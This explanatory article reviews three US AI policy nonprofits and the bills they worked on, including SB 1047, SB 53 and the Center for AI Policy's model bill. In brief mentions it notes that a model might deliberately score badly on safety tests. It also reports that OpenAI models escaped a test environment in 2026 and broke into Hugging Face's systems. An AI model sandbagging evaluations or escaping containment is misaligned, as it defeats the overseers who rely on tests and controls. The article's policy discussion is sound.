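# Leaders of three US AI policy nonprofits reviewed by Zvi Mowshowitz: Jason Green-Lowe, Sneha Revanur and Daniel Colson

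## How Mowshowitz reviews charities, and what SB 1047 proposed

The Center for AI Policy, Encode and the AI Policy Institute are American nonprofits that set out to influence how governments regulate artificial intelligence. Jason Green-Lowe was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, which Thomas Larsen co-founded and which lobbied Congress for mandatory safety standards. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which began as a volunteer network of young activists. Daniel Colson leads the AI Policy Institute, best known for its opinion polls about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, has recommended all three groups. He published long lists of charities worth funding, the Big Nonprofits Posts, in 2024 and 2025, and gives priority to groups that are "helping ensure AI does not kill everyone".

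SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety duties of companies that build very large AI models. Encode helped campaign for it, the AI Policy Institute polled the public about it, and Mowshowitz compared the Center for AI Policy's draft law with it.

### The grant rounds behind the posts

The posts grew out of Mowshowitz's work for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant programme financed largely by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Mowshowitz explains in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that Tallinn created it in large part so that others would make his donation decisions and he would not have to wonder whether everyone he talked to was after money. The fund asks outside "recommenders" to judge the applications, and Mowshowitz served as one in 2021, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

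The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", and describes it in *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). An applicant that wins a speculation grant, a payment made ahead of the main round, is guaranteed a review. Each recommender then draws a marginal utility function for each application, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the group already has. The curve usually slopes down, since the first $100,000 might keep a small group alive while the fifth $100,000 might do very little. Recommenders talk to each other and redraw their curves. Tallinn draws his own curves for the recommenders, which set how far he defers to each of them. Software calculates the grants from these curves, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

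Lightcone Commons, a newer funding platform, uses the same method. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that participants take turns, each giving the next slice of money to whichever group still ranks highest on their own curves. Because no majority has to agree, one enthusiastic recommender can send a large sum to a group that the others would not fund.

The published figures for the three groups support this. In both 2024 and 2025 Mowshowitz sat on the Freedom Track, a panel of three alongside a Main Track of six and a Fairness Track of three. The totals below add up all the tracks and a "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. The 2025 amounts come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

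| Group | Freedom Track, 2024 | Total, 2024 | Freedom Track, 2025 | Total, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | $64,000 | $288,000 | none listed | none listed |
| Encode | $21,000 | $50,000 | $504,000 | $516,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $142,000 | $584,000 | $1,635,000 |

Mowshowitz's panel accounted for all of the AI Policy Institute's recommended funding in 2024 and nearly all of Encode's in 2025. The Center for AI Policy got most of its money from the Main Track. The fund reports amounts by track, not by person, so we can't tell how much Mowshowitz himself wanted each group to receive. The programme's total recommendations rose from $19 million in 2024 to $34 million in 2025.

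Mowshowitz warned in *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024) that the review process was "highly time constrained". Although he put in well over the required hours, he could not seriously investigate every promising application and fell back on rules of thumb. He tells readers to assume that no group got the attention it deserved, unless he already knew it from elsewhere. The time pressure was worse in the 2026 round, when recommenders faced more than 200 applications, even after a first filter, with a nominal 30 hours each, or about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz says he has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still thought the process "was clearly breaking down".

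### What the ratings mean

The 2024 post drew on that year's SFF round and left out most of the applicants. The 2025 post combined the 2024 and 2025 rounds and added some groups that had applied to neither. Each entry gives a group's focus, its leader and two ratings, usually with a few paragraphs of opinion.

The first rating is the confidence level. High confidence means that Mowshowitz has enough information to be sure the group is "at least a good pick". Medium and low mean that he is less sure the choice is wise and that donors should do more checking of their own. The scale therefore combines how good a group is with how much Mowshowitz knows about it, which a donor might want to judge separately. In 2025 he somewhat lowered his confidence in groups he had last examined in 2024 and not heard from since, only because his information was old. He says low confidence "is still high praise",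 since most organisations would not come close to making the list. All three groups got high confidence in 2024, and Encode and the AI Policy Institute kept it in 2025.

Mowshowitz assigns these labels alone and with limited time, so they are sometimes inconsistent. In the 2025 entry for the Existential Risk Observatory, a small group that works on how governments could pause AI development, he writes that he has moved it down to low confidence, but the heading still shows medium.

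The second rating, funding needed, estimates how much more money a group could use. Low means less than about $250,000 could probably fund the group fully. Medium means about $250,000 to $2 million, and high means the group could probably make good use of more than about $2 million. Mowshowitz reserves "high" for groups he is confident could use more after their SFF grant. By 2025 many more groups qualified for "high", because nearly everyone was trying to grow, but he did not change the thresholds.

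Mowshowitz's lists contain no bad reviews. He leaves a group out, without saying so, if he thinks it would be a poor choice for further donations even within its own field, or if he expects his full opinion to do it more harm than good. But a group may also be missing because it asked to be, because he had never heard of it, or because he ran out of time. The Center for AI Policy appears among the policy groups in 2024 but not in 2025, and its absence alone doesn't show what he thought of it.

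The posts review organizations, not people. Mowshowitz admits that the "leader" in an entry is sometimes whoever was in charge of fundraising. He includes the leader's name partly because AI nonprofits have such similar names that readers need a way to check which one he means.

There is no 2026 edition. Mowshowitz was still planning one in the summer, but on 1 December 2026 he wrote in *Giving Tuesday* that he had not had time to renew the list, and offered a shorter update on his top picks instead. The 2025 scales are therefore the latest.

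### How he judges advocacy, and what his own stake is

A lobbying group's effects are hard to judge, because a bill may pass or fail for many reasons and a meeting with a senator's staff looks much the same whether or not it changed anyone's mind. Mowshowitz therefore relies on track records. In policy work, he especially favors people who have shown that they can "build and use connections and cause real movement". He thinks small groups can achieve a lot if they know where to go, but that most think tanks are mostly a waste of money, even for donors who share their aims.

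This approach is sensible but has two weaknesses. First, much of the evidence is private. Mowshowitz's praise for the Center for AI Safety, a larger research and advocacy group, rests partly on achievements that he says he knows about but cannot disclose, so readers have to take his word for them. Second, a new group has no record to examine. The Center for AI Policy was just starting out when he rated it in 2024, so he relied instead on the quality of the law it had drafted.

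His other rule is that donors should apply their own politics and judgement, not his. If you think a group advocates bad policy or works ineffectively, he writes, "don't fund them!" Someone who opposes strict AI regulation therefore has no reason to act on a high rating for a group that advocates it.

Some of his general advice also applies to the three groups. He warns donors against asking only what the next dollar would do, because that rewards charities for putting their most valuable work at risk and penalizes them for running lean. He wants donors to reward good past work and to stop making proven people justify themselves every year. He thinks the best opportunities are often ones a donor knows about personally, since large funders have probably already paid for the obvious ones.

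Mowshowitz is an interested party in several ways, most of which he discloses. He helped direct SFF money to the groups he then recommended to the public. The Freedom Track's 2024 recommendations included $33,000 for Balsa, the policy nonprofit he runs, although the published figures do not show who on the panel proposed it. Anonymous donors fund his full-time writing, and he says they never try to influence him. In 2026 he became an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which pays evaluators 2% of the money that funders allocate through them. His 2024 post mentions that he has been involved in "bill minutia", and his 2025 post that he has collaborated with the Secure AI Project, another advocacy group. He also supported SB 1047, so the groups he credits with helping that bill were working for something he wanted.

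American tax law puts most such groups in one of two categories. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3), but the law limits how much the group may lobby. A 501(c)(4) may lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Some organisations run one of each, and Mowshowitz advises donors to the Center for AI Safety to consider its 501(c)(4) first if the choice does not affect their taxes.

### What SB 1047 would have required

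Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Mowshowitz went through that first version section by section in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*.

The duties applied to developers of "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP), or if one could reasonably expect it to match the best existing models on standard tests. No developer had yet reached 10^26 FLOP. Mowshowitz thought that at most three existing models, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and possibly Claude, might meet the second criterion.

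Before training such a model, a developer had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, leaving a margin for error and allowing for later modifications, such as giving the model new tools. The bill covered harm on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Models derived from an existing model were exempt from the determination, and a developer could make the determination more or less automatically if its model would perform worse than one already judged safe.

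A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but had to keep outsiders from accessing it, be able to shut it down completely, and follow official guidance and industry best practices. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, give the state a copy and keep it up to date. The protocol had to set out tests, name the conditions that would trigger a shutdown and provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm. After training and testing, the developer could try again to make the determination. If it failed again, it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards to prevent harm and trace any that occurred.

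Developers also had to report safety incidents to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. Fines were modest, but courts could order stronger remedies, up to deletion of the model. The bill also protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to verify their customers' identities, and set up a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which Mowshowitz thought was a terrible idea.

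### The dispute, the amendments and the veto

Wiener argued that the rules applied only to the largest systems, that legislators had let social media grow unchecked and regretted it, and that Congress was unlikely to act. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, called the bill "a very sensible approach". Mowshowitz expected it to be "net helpful", mainly because it placed almost no requirements on developers who were not near the frontier. He mostly complained that it was too weak. A developer could escape the rules by making its model score badly on the tests, and a sufficiently aware model might score badly on purpose. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so it would be little use once other people had copies.

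Dean Ball, a policy analyst who became one of the bill's most prominent opponents, argued that it would apply the precautionary principle to all AI development and effectively outlaw new open source models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and alter. Ball added that the bill would affect start-ups as well as large companies, because its definition also covered any model that performed as well as a very large one.

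Mowshowitz's argument about scope was stronger for the bill's text as it stood. No open model then available came near the threshold, and he expected the next candidates to come from companies such as Meta and Mistral. Ball's worry is stronger for future models. If an open developer reached the frontier and could not show that its model was safe, it would have to keep outsiders away from the model, so it could not release it openly. Ball would call that a ban. Mowshowitz replies that anyone who fears such a ban is conceding that powerful open models cannot pass a safety check, which is a reason to require one. They disagree about who should bear the burden when nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, and redrafting the definitions could not settle that.

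Redrafting could address the complaint about start-ups, and the legislature largely did so. The final bill dropped the test of comparable performance and covered a new model only if its training both used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. Amendments in August 2024 removed the Frontier Model Division, replaced "reasonable assurance" with a duty of "reasonable care", and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 votes to 1. Both chambers passed the amended version at the end of August, each by roughly three to one.

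Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to singling out models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. This was nearly the opposite of Ball's complaint. Newsom was also objecting to the feature Mowshowitz had liked best, the light burden on everyone away from the frontier. The next year Wiener introduced SB 53, a narrower bill on transparency and whistleblowers at frontier developers, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

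## Jason Green-Lowe, Thomas Larsen and the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy opened in June 2023 and closed in 2025. It wanted Congress to pass safety laws binding every American developer of the most advanced AI. Its first team was four volunteers with no political experience. Jason Green-Lowe, a product safety lawyer who had also worked as a data scientist, joined as legislative director and later became executive director.

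Green-Lowe explained the strategy in a May 2025 funding appeal. Congress can overrule state laws, and it seldom repeals its own, which outlast any president's executive orders. He argued that voluntary standards would not be enough because one company could ignore them and release a dangerous model. He did not ask for a pause on building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), although he thought an enforceable global pause would probably protect people better. Raising the idea with congressional staff led to "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting".

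The group focused on federal policy but also supported California's SB 1047. The day after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, the group urged him in *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024) to work with legislators to pass something similar. Green-Lowe complained that Newsom had rejected the bill even though its sponsors had already amended it several times to meet objections.

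Larsen had left that spring, less than a year after starting the group. According to Green-Lowe, Larsen had found political change harder than he expected, and doubted that so small a group could succeed before someone deployed superintelligence. He also wanted to do research, long-form writing and forecasting, which the group didn't need from him day to day. Consistent with this account, he next joined the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, its scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz reports that the US vice president read it and took it seriously. Green-Lowe stayed on, and in 2025 began a series of essays urging donors to spend more on advocacy and less on research.

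### The model bill of April 2024

The group's main product was a complete model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. In *Model Legislation* (2024), the group invited congressional offices to use all or part of the text. Mowshowitz went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* (2024).

The bill would have created a federal agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The president would appoint its head, subject to Senate approval. Senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. The agency would sort AI systems into four tiers.

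| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | At first, those whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern | At first, those at or above 10^24 FLOP that fit no higher tier | Register the training plan and test the model every month |
| High concern | Those with a capability that could pose a major security risk, or at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
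| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

A medium-concern model moved up a tier if it scored 80% on any of the benchmarks listed in the bill. The developer then needed four permits, for the hardware, the training, possession of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and deployment. It had to apply again if it substantially expanded its hardware, gave the model a feature it had not declared or released the model to a substantially different group of users. Makers of specialized systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill exempted existing systems.

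Officials would score each application. For a training permit, they would consider whether the developer had a theory predicting how the model's abilities would develop, a plan to stop if the prediction failed, and protection against the model escaping. For deployment, they would look for evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning it would reliably act as intended, and for a way to shut it down. A panel of three randomly chosen judges would have 60 days to decide. A rejected applicant could go to an appeal board and then to the courts.

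Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Because this is five times the medium-concern line, the developer must first register who will train the model, where and for what purpose, and the maximum computing power they will use. It then tests the model every month. In the fourth month the model scores 82% on one of the benchmarks. The developer has to report this and stop training, because the model now counts as high-concern. To finish and release it, the developer needs all four permits. If it applied for them one after another and each panel took the full 60 days, the decisions alone would take 240 days.

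Under the bill, those responsible for training a model after the panel had refused a permit would commit a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would be only a misdemeanor, punishable by six months to a year. Mowshowitz disliked the incentive this gave developers not to apply. He also objected that deliberately lowering a benchmark score would be only a misdemeanor, since he considered it at least as bad as lying on an application.

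SB 1047, in its final form, would not have covered this run, whatever the model could do. Its threshold was 10^26 FLOP, twenty times the size of the run and a hundred times the Center for AI Policy's threshold. SB 1047's threshold helped determine whether a new model fell under the law's safety duties, while crossing the Center's would have required only registration and monthly tests. The expensive part of the Center's plan, the permits, depended mainly on what a model could do and how close it was to the frontier. Mowshowitz thought 10^24 FLOP was too low. It would have covered more developers every year as computing got cheaper, though the burden on most of them would have been light.

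The bill would also hold developers strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved negligence, with an exception for honest error. The government and private parties could sue, and courts could award punitive damages. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that their model was open source or that nobody had foreseen its misbehavior.

In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize model weights, limit access to hardware or halt frontier AI work. The emergency could last up to a year, after which only Congress could extend it.

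### What Mowshowitz made of it

Mowshowitz picked out eleven core ideas in the bill and strongly agreed with seven, including monitoring hardware and training runs, tightening the requirements as models become more capable, and stopping when nobody knows how to continue safely. He also supported criminal penalties for knowingly defying the rules and protection for whistleblowers. He accepted strict liability in principle but thought the bill set it about as high as was reasonable.

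The scoring worried him more. Officials could consider an applicant's reputation, so a government might refuse a permit to someone it disliked (he mentioned Elon Musk) or shut out newcomers. A company might also spend heavily preparing to train or release a model without knowing what would get it approved. He wanted more of the criteria to be firm requirements, but he recognized that companies can game firm rules, and that rules strict enough to stop a determined cheat would be harder on everyone else. He never settled how much discretion was right, and doubted the bill had found the balance.

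He thought the appeals process favored the wrong side. Criminal courts give defendants extra chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake they can make. Here the worst mistake is approving a dangerous model, yet the company got several tries at approval.

Open models raised a similar problem. The bill told officials to weigh the models' benefits fairly and make no automatic decisions about them, but Mowshowitz calculated that an open model would fail five of the eight deployment criteria, since its developer could not monitor it, shut it down or stop people from removing its safeguards. He concluded that the bill should simply have banned open weights for high-concern models. He accepts that anyone who sees little catastrophic risk should oppose the bill.

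Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is government action that stops speech before it happens, and American courts rarely allow it. Mowshowitz replied that critics from such places raise false alarms about every bill, and that he wished for critics who could tell an unconstitutional law from a merely unwise one. His complaint may be fair, but it doesn't settle whether the bill is constitutional. Requiring a permit to train or release a model would restrain speech only if courts treated those acts as speech, and he does not discuss whether they would.

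Mowshowitz seriously answered Matt Mittelsteadt, who had mocked the severability clause, which sets out what happens if a court strikes down part of the law. This clause called for courts to amend an unconstitutional provision instead of removing it, to keep as much of its safety effect as the Constitution allowed. Mittelsteadt took this to mean that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz also disliked the clause at first, but decided it was good law because under it judges would follow Congress's intent. He is right that the clause defers to the Constitution. But he concedes that American courts do not normally rewrite statutes this way, so they might well have refused.

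Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" he had read in his career. He objected most to the agency's rulemaking powers. If Congress rejected one of its rules, the agency could change a threshold or penalty by 20% and reissue it as a new rule. Mowshowitz agreed that this was a trick and wanted it removed. Because Chilson had found a real fault in the bill, his criticism fits poorly with Mowshowitz's conclusion that opponents disliked it because it was well written and would do its job.

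On emergency powers, Mowshowitz argued that a president facing an imminent threat from an AI would have to act somehow, and asked critics for a better alternative. He showed the bill to an acquaintance with political experience outside AI, who called it "a very good v1" but thought an existing agency should run the system.

Later in 2024 Mowshowitz rated his confidence in the group as high and its funding need as medium. He described its draft as "the bill people are hallucinating when they talk about SB 1047", but very well written. He valued having such a text ready because Congress might act only after a catastrophe, and then in a hurry. The group closed before he published his 2025 list, which did not include it.

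### What the group achieved in Congress

Green-Lowe counted 406 congressional meetings in just under two years, while the center averaged about six full-time staff. He concedes that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with junior congressional staff. He puts more weight on the senior staff who met the group repeatedly and asked for its advice.

Better evidence of influence comes from three draft bills whose sponsors accepted the group's edits. The changes included giving a safety office more power and keeping safety officials financially independent. Green-Lowe does not name the sponsors, since that would break Washington's norms, so outsiders cannot check how much the edits mattered. None of the bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress.

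The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for labs that sell synthetic DNA. The bill did not become law. The group also endorsed two candidates for Congress. One of them, Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI company chiefs with pointed questions that echoed the group's candidate survey.

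This is a respectable record for a small new group, but it mostly shows activity rather than results, and a former colleague wrote after the closure that nobody really knows how much impact the group had. Green-Lowe had never expected quick results. He wanted congressional staff to know and trust the group's proposals by the time a disaster or "warning shot" made Congress want to act, much as the 11 September 2001 attacks led to the PATRIOT Act. He thought safety advocates had wasted such a chance in spring 2023 because they had neither a bill nor lobbyists.

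This plan's weakness was that the group had to survive until the moment came. It no longer existed in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Green-Lowe had been preparing for that kind of event.

### Why the money ran out

In May 2025 the group had about $150,000 left and was spending about $133,000 a month. The $288,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2024 would have lasted just over two months at that rate.

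Green-Lowe says the group's funding fell suddenly in 2025, by more than half. The year before, several donors had written six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Michael Dickens, a donor who publishes his reasoning, had reviewed the group favorably. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others turned it down. Some told Green-Lowe that other groups looked more promising or that politics no longer seemed an effective route, and some had heard from third parties that the group was a poor choice. None gave him a specific criticism. He later agreed with a reader who suspected that funders had given too much weight to Larsen's departure.

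The former colleague puts more of the blame on the group itself, saying it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about how to pursue its mission, which contributed to two founding members leaving early. On this account, Larsen's departure resulted partly from problems that could reasonably worry a funder. But the colleague thinks funders set the bar for advocacy too high, and estimates that less than 3% of AI safety money goes to it.

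Green-Lowe wrote his essays about that wider complaint. Using public websites and LinkedIn, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He argues that research changes policy only when someone takes it to lawmakers, so an extra researcher adds little while advocates are scarce. He also argues that much of the research is too abstract to help anyone write a law.

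The argument is good if researchers already know which laws would work. Someone who doubts this has a reason to fund more research first, especially since a badly designed law can last for decades and clumsy lobbying can make a safety question partisan. The former colleague accepts these risks and thinks they justify a higher standard for advocacy, but not as high as the one funders have set.

A general dislike of advocacy cannot be the whole explanation. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about as much money for the AI Policy Institute as the Center for AI Policy needed to run for a year. At least one major funder was therefore still willing to pay for political work but chose other groups. That suggests doubts about the Center in particular, although few other large funders were backing advocacy.

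### Permits and federal policy in 2026

The Center for AI Policy moved away from its original permit system before it closed. In April 2025 it published a new version of its bill, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which Green-Lowe described as friendlier to Republicans. Under the bill, private auditors would examine frontier models, and a small government office would check their work. The office could block a model's deployment if it found the audit unsatisfactory.

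Congress's main proposal of 2026 is closer to this version. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), the office of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, invited comments on a draft he had written with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft required large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and be audited twice a year. It also would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. A developer that did badly in an audit could face penalties but still release its model.

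Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the developer with the 5 × 10^24 FLOP run would be exempt. Large developers must have an outside auditor check each year whether they follow their own safety plans. Licensed verifiers also judge whether the plans are good enough if the developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

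The FRONTIER Act lets the government raise its computing threshold but not lower it. This is a serious flaw, because as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power, more of those models will fall below the threshold. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill leaned the other way, telling the agency to correct thresholds that proved inadequate but not those that proved needlessly strict. Mowshowitz had asked for a rule that worked in both directions.

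The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). This reverses the default in the 2024 model bill, which would have kept a high-concern model off the market until officials approved it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, welcomed the power to halt a deployment but questioned leaving the first decision to companies with a strong incentive to release. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee.

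The executive branch has come closer to a permit system without a new law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice. Mowshowitz had worried that the 2024 model bill gave officials too much discretion, but it promised applicants a decision within 60 days and a right of appeal. Congress has added no such protections to the 2026 arrangement.

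## Sneha Revanur and Encode

Sneha Revanur founded Encode as a teenager. It helped pass laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, whereas the Center for AI Policy, which put most of its effort into Congress, closed before any bill it had worked on became law. The state laws require much less of developers than the permits the Center proposed would have.

### From student network to professional lobby

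Revanur started Encode Justice in July 2020, when she was 15. It first campaigned against Proposition 25, a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms estimating the risk of releasing each defendant. Voters rejected the measure that November. According to an older page on Encode's website, its members also testified before state legislatures and city councils for limits on public use of facial recognition, and taught young people in Chicago about AI.

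Revanur explained her early thinking in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In 2020 she believed politicians were paying too little attention to AI, and that society would gradually hand it more authority in areas such as criminal justice. She feared that the technology wouldn't be good enough, and that people would defer to biased or unreliable systems to save effort. Now she fears that people underestimate what AI can do. Friends had little success arguing her into this view. She changed her mind after ChatGPT came out in her first year at college and she began using language models every day.

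Encode added catastrophic risk to its older concerns. A later list of Encode's work includes a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission about Replika, an AI companion app, and a campaign to have Congress authorize the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body. The group also drew up a 22-point platform for AI development, which the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio endorsed.

Revanur says Encode could get many people in a state to phone their member of Congress through its volunteer network, but struggled to turn the calls into political results. She also disliked claiming to speak for the public when people's views on AI were varied and often half-formed. Encode now brings together groups that already have a position, such as child-safety organizations, and lets them speak for themselves.

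The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about ten times as much funding for Encode in 2025 as in 2024. In October 2025 the group still had only three full-time employees, and Revanur, then a student at Stanford, was not one of them, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. By August 2026 Encode listed a team of ten, with Revanur as founder and president, Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen as co-executive directors, and Nathan Calvin as general counsel. Its director of California policy, Seve Christian, had been the lead legislative staffer on SB 53.

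### The vetoed bill and its successor

In California, an outside organization can formally sponsor a bill, which can let it take part in negotiating the text. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, and Gandhi led that work, according to his profile at Tech Policy Press. Revanur says the group recruited labor unions and Hollywood actors and coordinated letters of support.

Revanur regards the veto of SB 1047 as a setback that helped. The campaign had built a coalition, made legislators familiar with the idea of regulating frontier AI and given Encode a working relationship with Senator Scott Wiener's office. It also got the attention of Governor Newsom, who convened a group of experts after the veto, and their advice shaped the next bill. But she suspects that SB 1047 asked for too much too soon. She says it did not propose strict liability, but the word "liability" alone provoked opposition. She now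 prefers to start with something a few companies already do voluntarily and make it law for all of them.

SB 53 follows that approach. Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) that its main transparency rules drew on the governor's experts. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release or substantially modify a frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law protects some whistleblowers, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

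SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, whatever their own policies said. SB 53 largely lets each company write its own safety rules and penalizes it for breaking them, so a company that promises little runs less risk of a penalty. The legislature also dropped a requirement for outside audits, which Revanur considered central to the original bill.

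Encode also formally sponsored SB 53. Revanur's most specific claim is that the group kept the bill's coverage of internal deployment, meaning a company's own use of its models, after industry lobbyists tried to remove it. This coverage matters because companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. Outsiders can't easily check who saved the provision, but its survival is a better test of Encode's influence than the bill's passage. Revanur concedes that the bill was easier to pass in 2025, when new reasoning models had already made legislators nervous and the governor's experts had recommended the core of the bill.

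She also points to the secure channel that lab employees can use to warn the state about internal risks. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened the safeguards. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while doing other work may not be protected.

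### New York, Illinois and Congress

A weak first law might have become the standard everywhere. Revanur answers that other states find it easier to act once one governor has signed a bill and taken credit for it. The next two laws support her argument.

| Law | Year signed | What developers must do | Encode's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | Formal sponsor |
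| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Disclose safety measures; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Supporter |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2026 | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Supporter |

State legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act. Leading the Future, a political committee that has raised $125 million to oppose strict AI regulation, later campaigned against Bores. Revanur thinks such spending can backfire by making its targets better known.

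The Illinois law is the first in the country to require third-party audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the law's first duties take effect.

Revanur admits that many companies were already publishing safety plans. She thinks these laws are valuable mainly because they give states the capacity to act quickly if Washington does not. That depends on states hiring people who understand the plans and can keep companies' secrets, and she says states are short of both expertise and security. Encode now also works on implementing the laws. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also treats implementation as important, because California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere.

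Congress could still override all three laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Encode backed a letter opposing the provision from 260 state lawmakers of both parties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and House Republicans then failed to add it to the annual defense bill, as Law360 recounts in *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

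In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a national AI policy, and the White House sent Congress a framework the following March. The framework proposed that states should not regulate AI development at all, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. That would threaten the core of the laws Encode had helped pass. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft also sought to block such laws, for three years. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that no preemption law would pass without support from both parties.

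Encode says it built and still runs the coalition against preemption. Billen holds monthly calls for hundreds of allies, including conservative family groups, bereaved parents who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, and singers who fear voice cloning. Encode deserves some of the credit for the 99 to 1 vote against preemption in 2025, but state attorneys general, dozens of consumer groups and lawmakers from both parties had also objected. Revanur says it is much easier to unite people against a common enemy than behind the same law, so the coalition's success is little evidence of which federal rules its members would accept. Encode would accept federal rules only if they go further than the states have.

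Supporters of preemption want companies to face one predictable standard. In January 2026 the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* asked for a temporary override of certain state laws while Congress wrote a national framework. The argument for a single standard is weaker for the laws Encode worked on than for the many other state AI laws, which differ more. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have adopted such similar rules that they amount to a national standard in practice.

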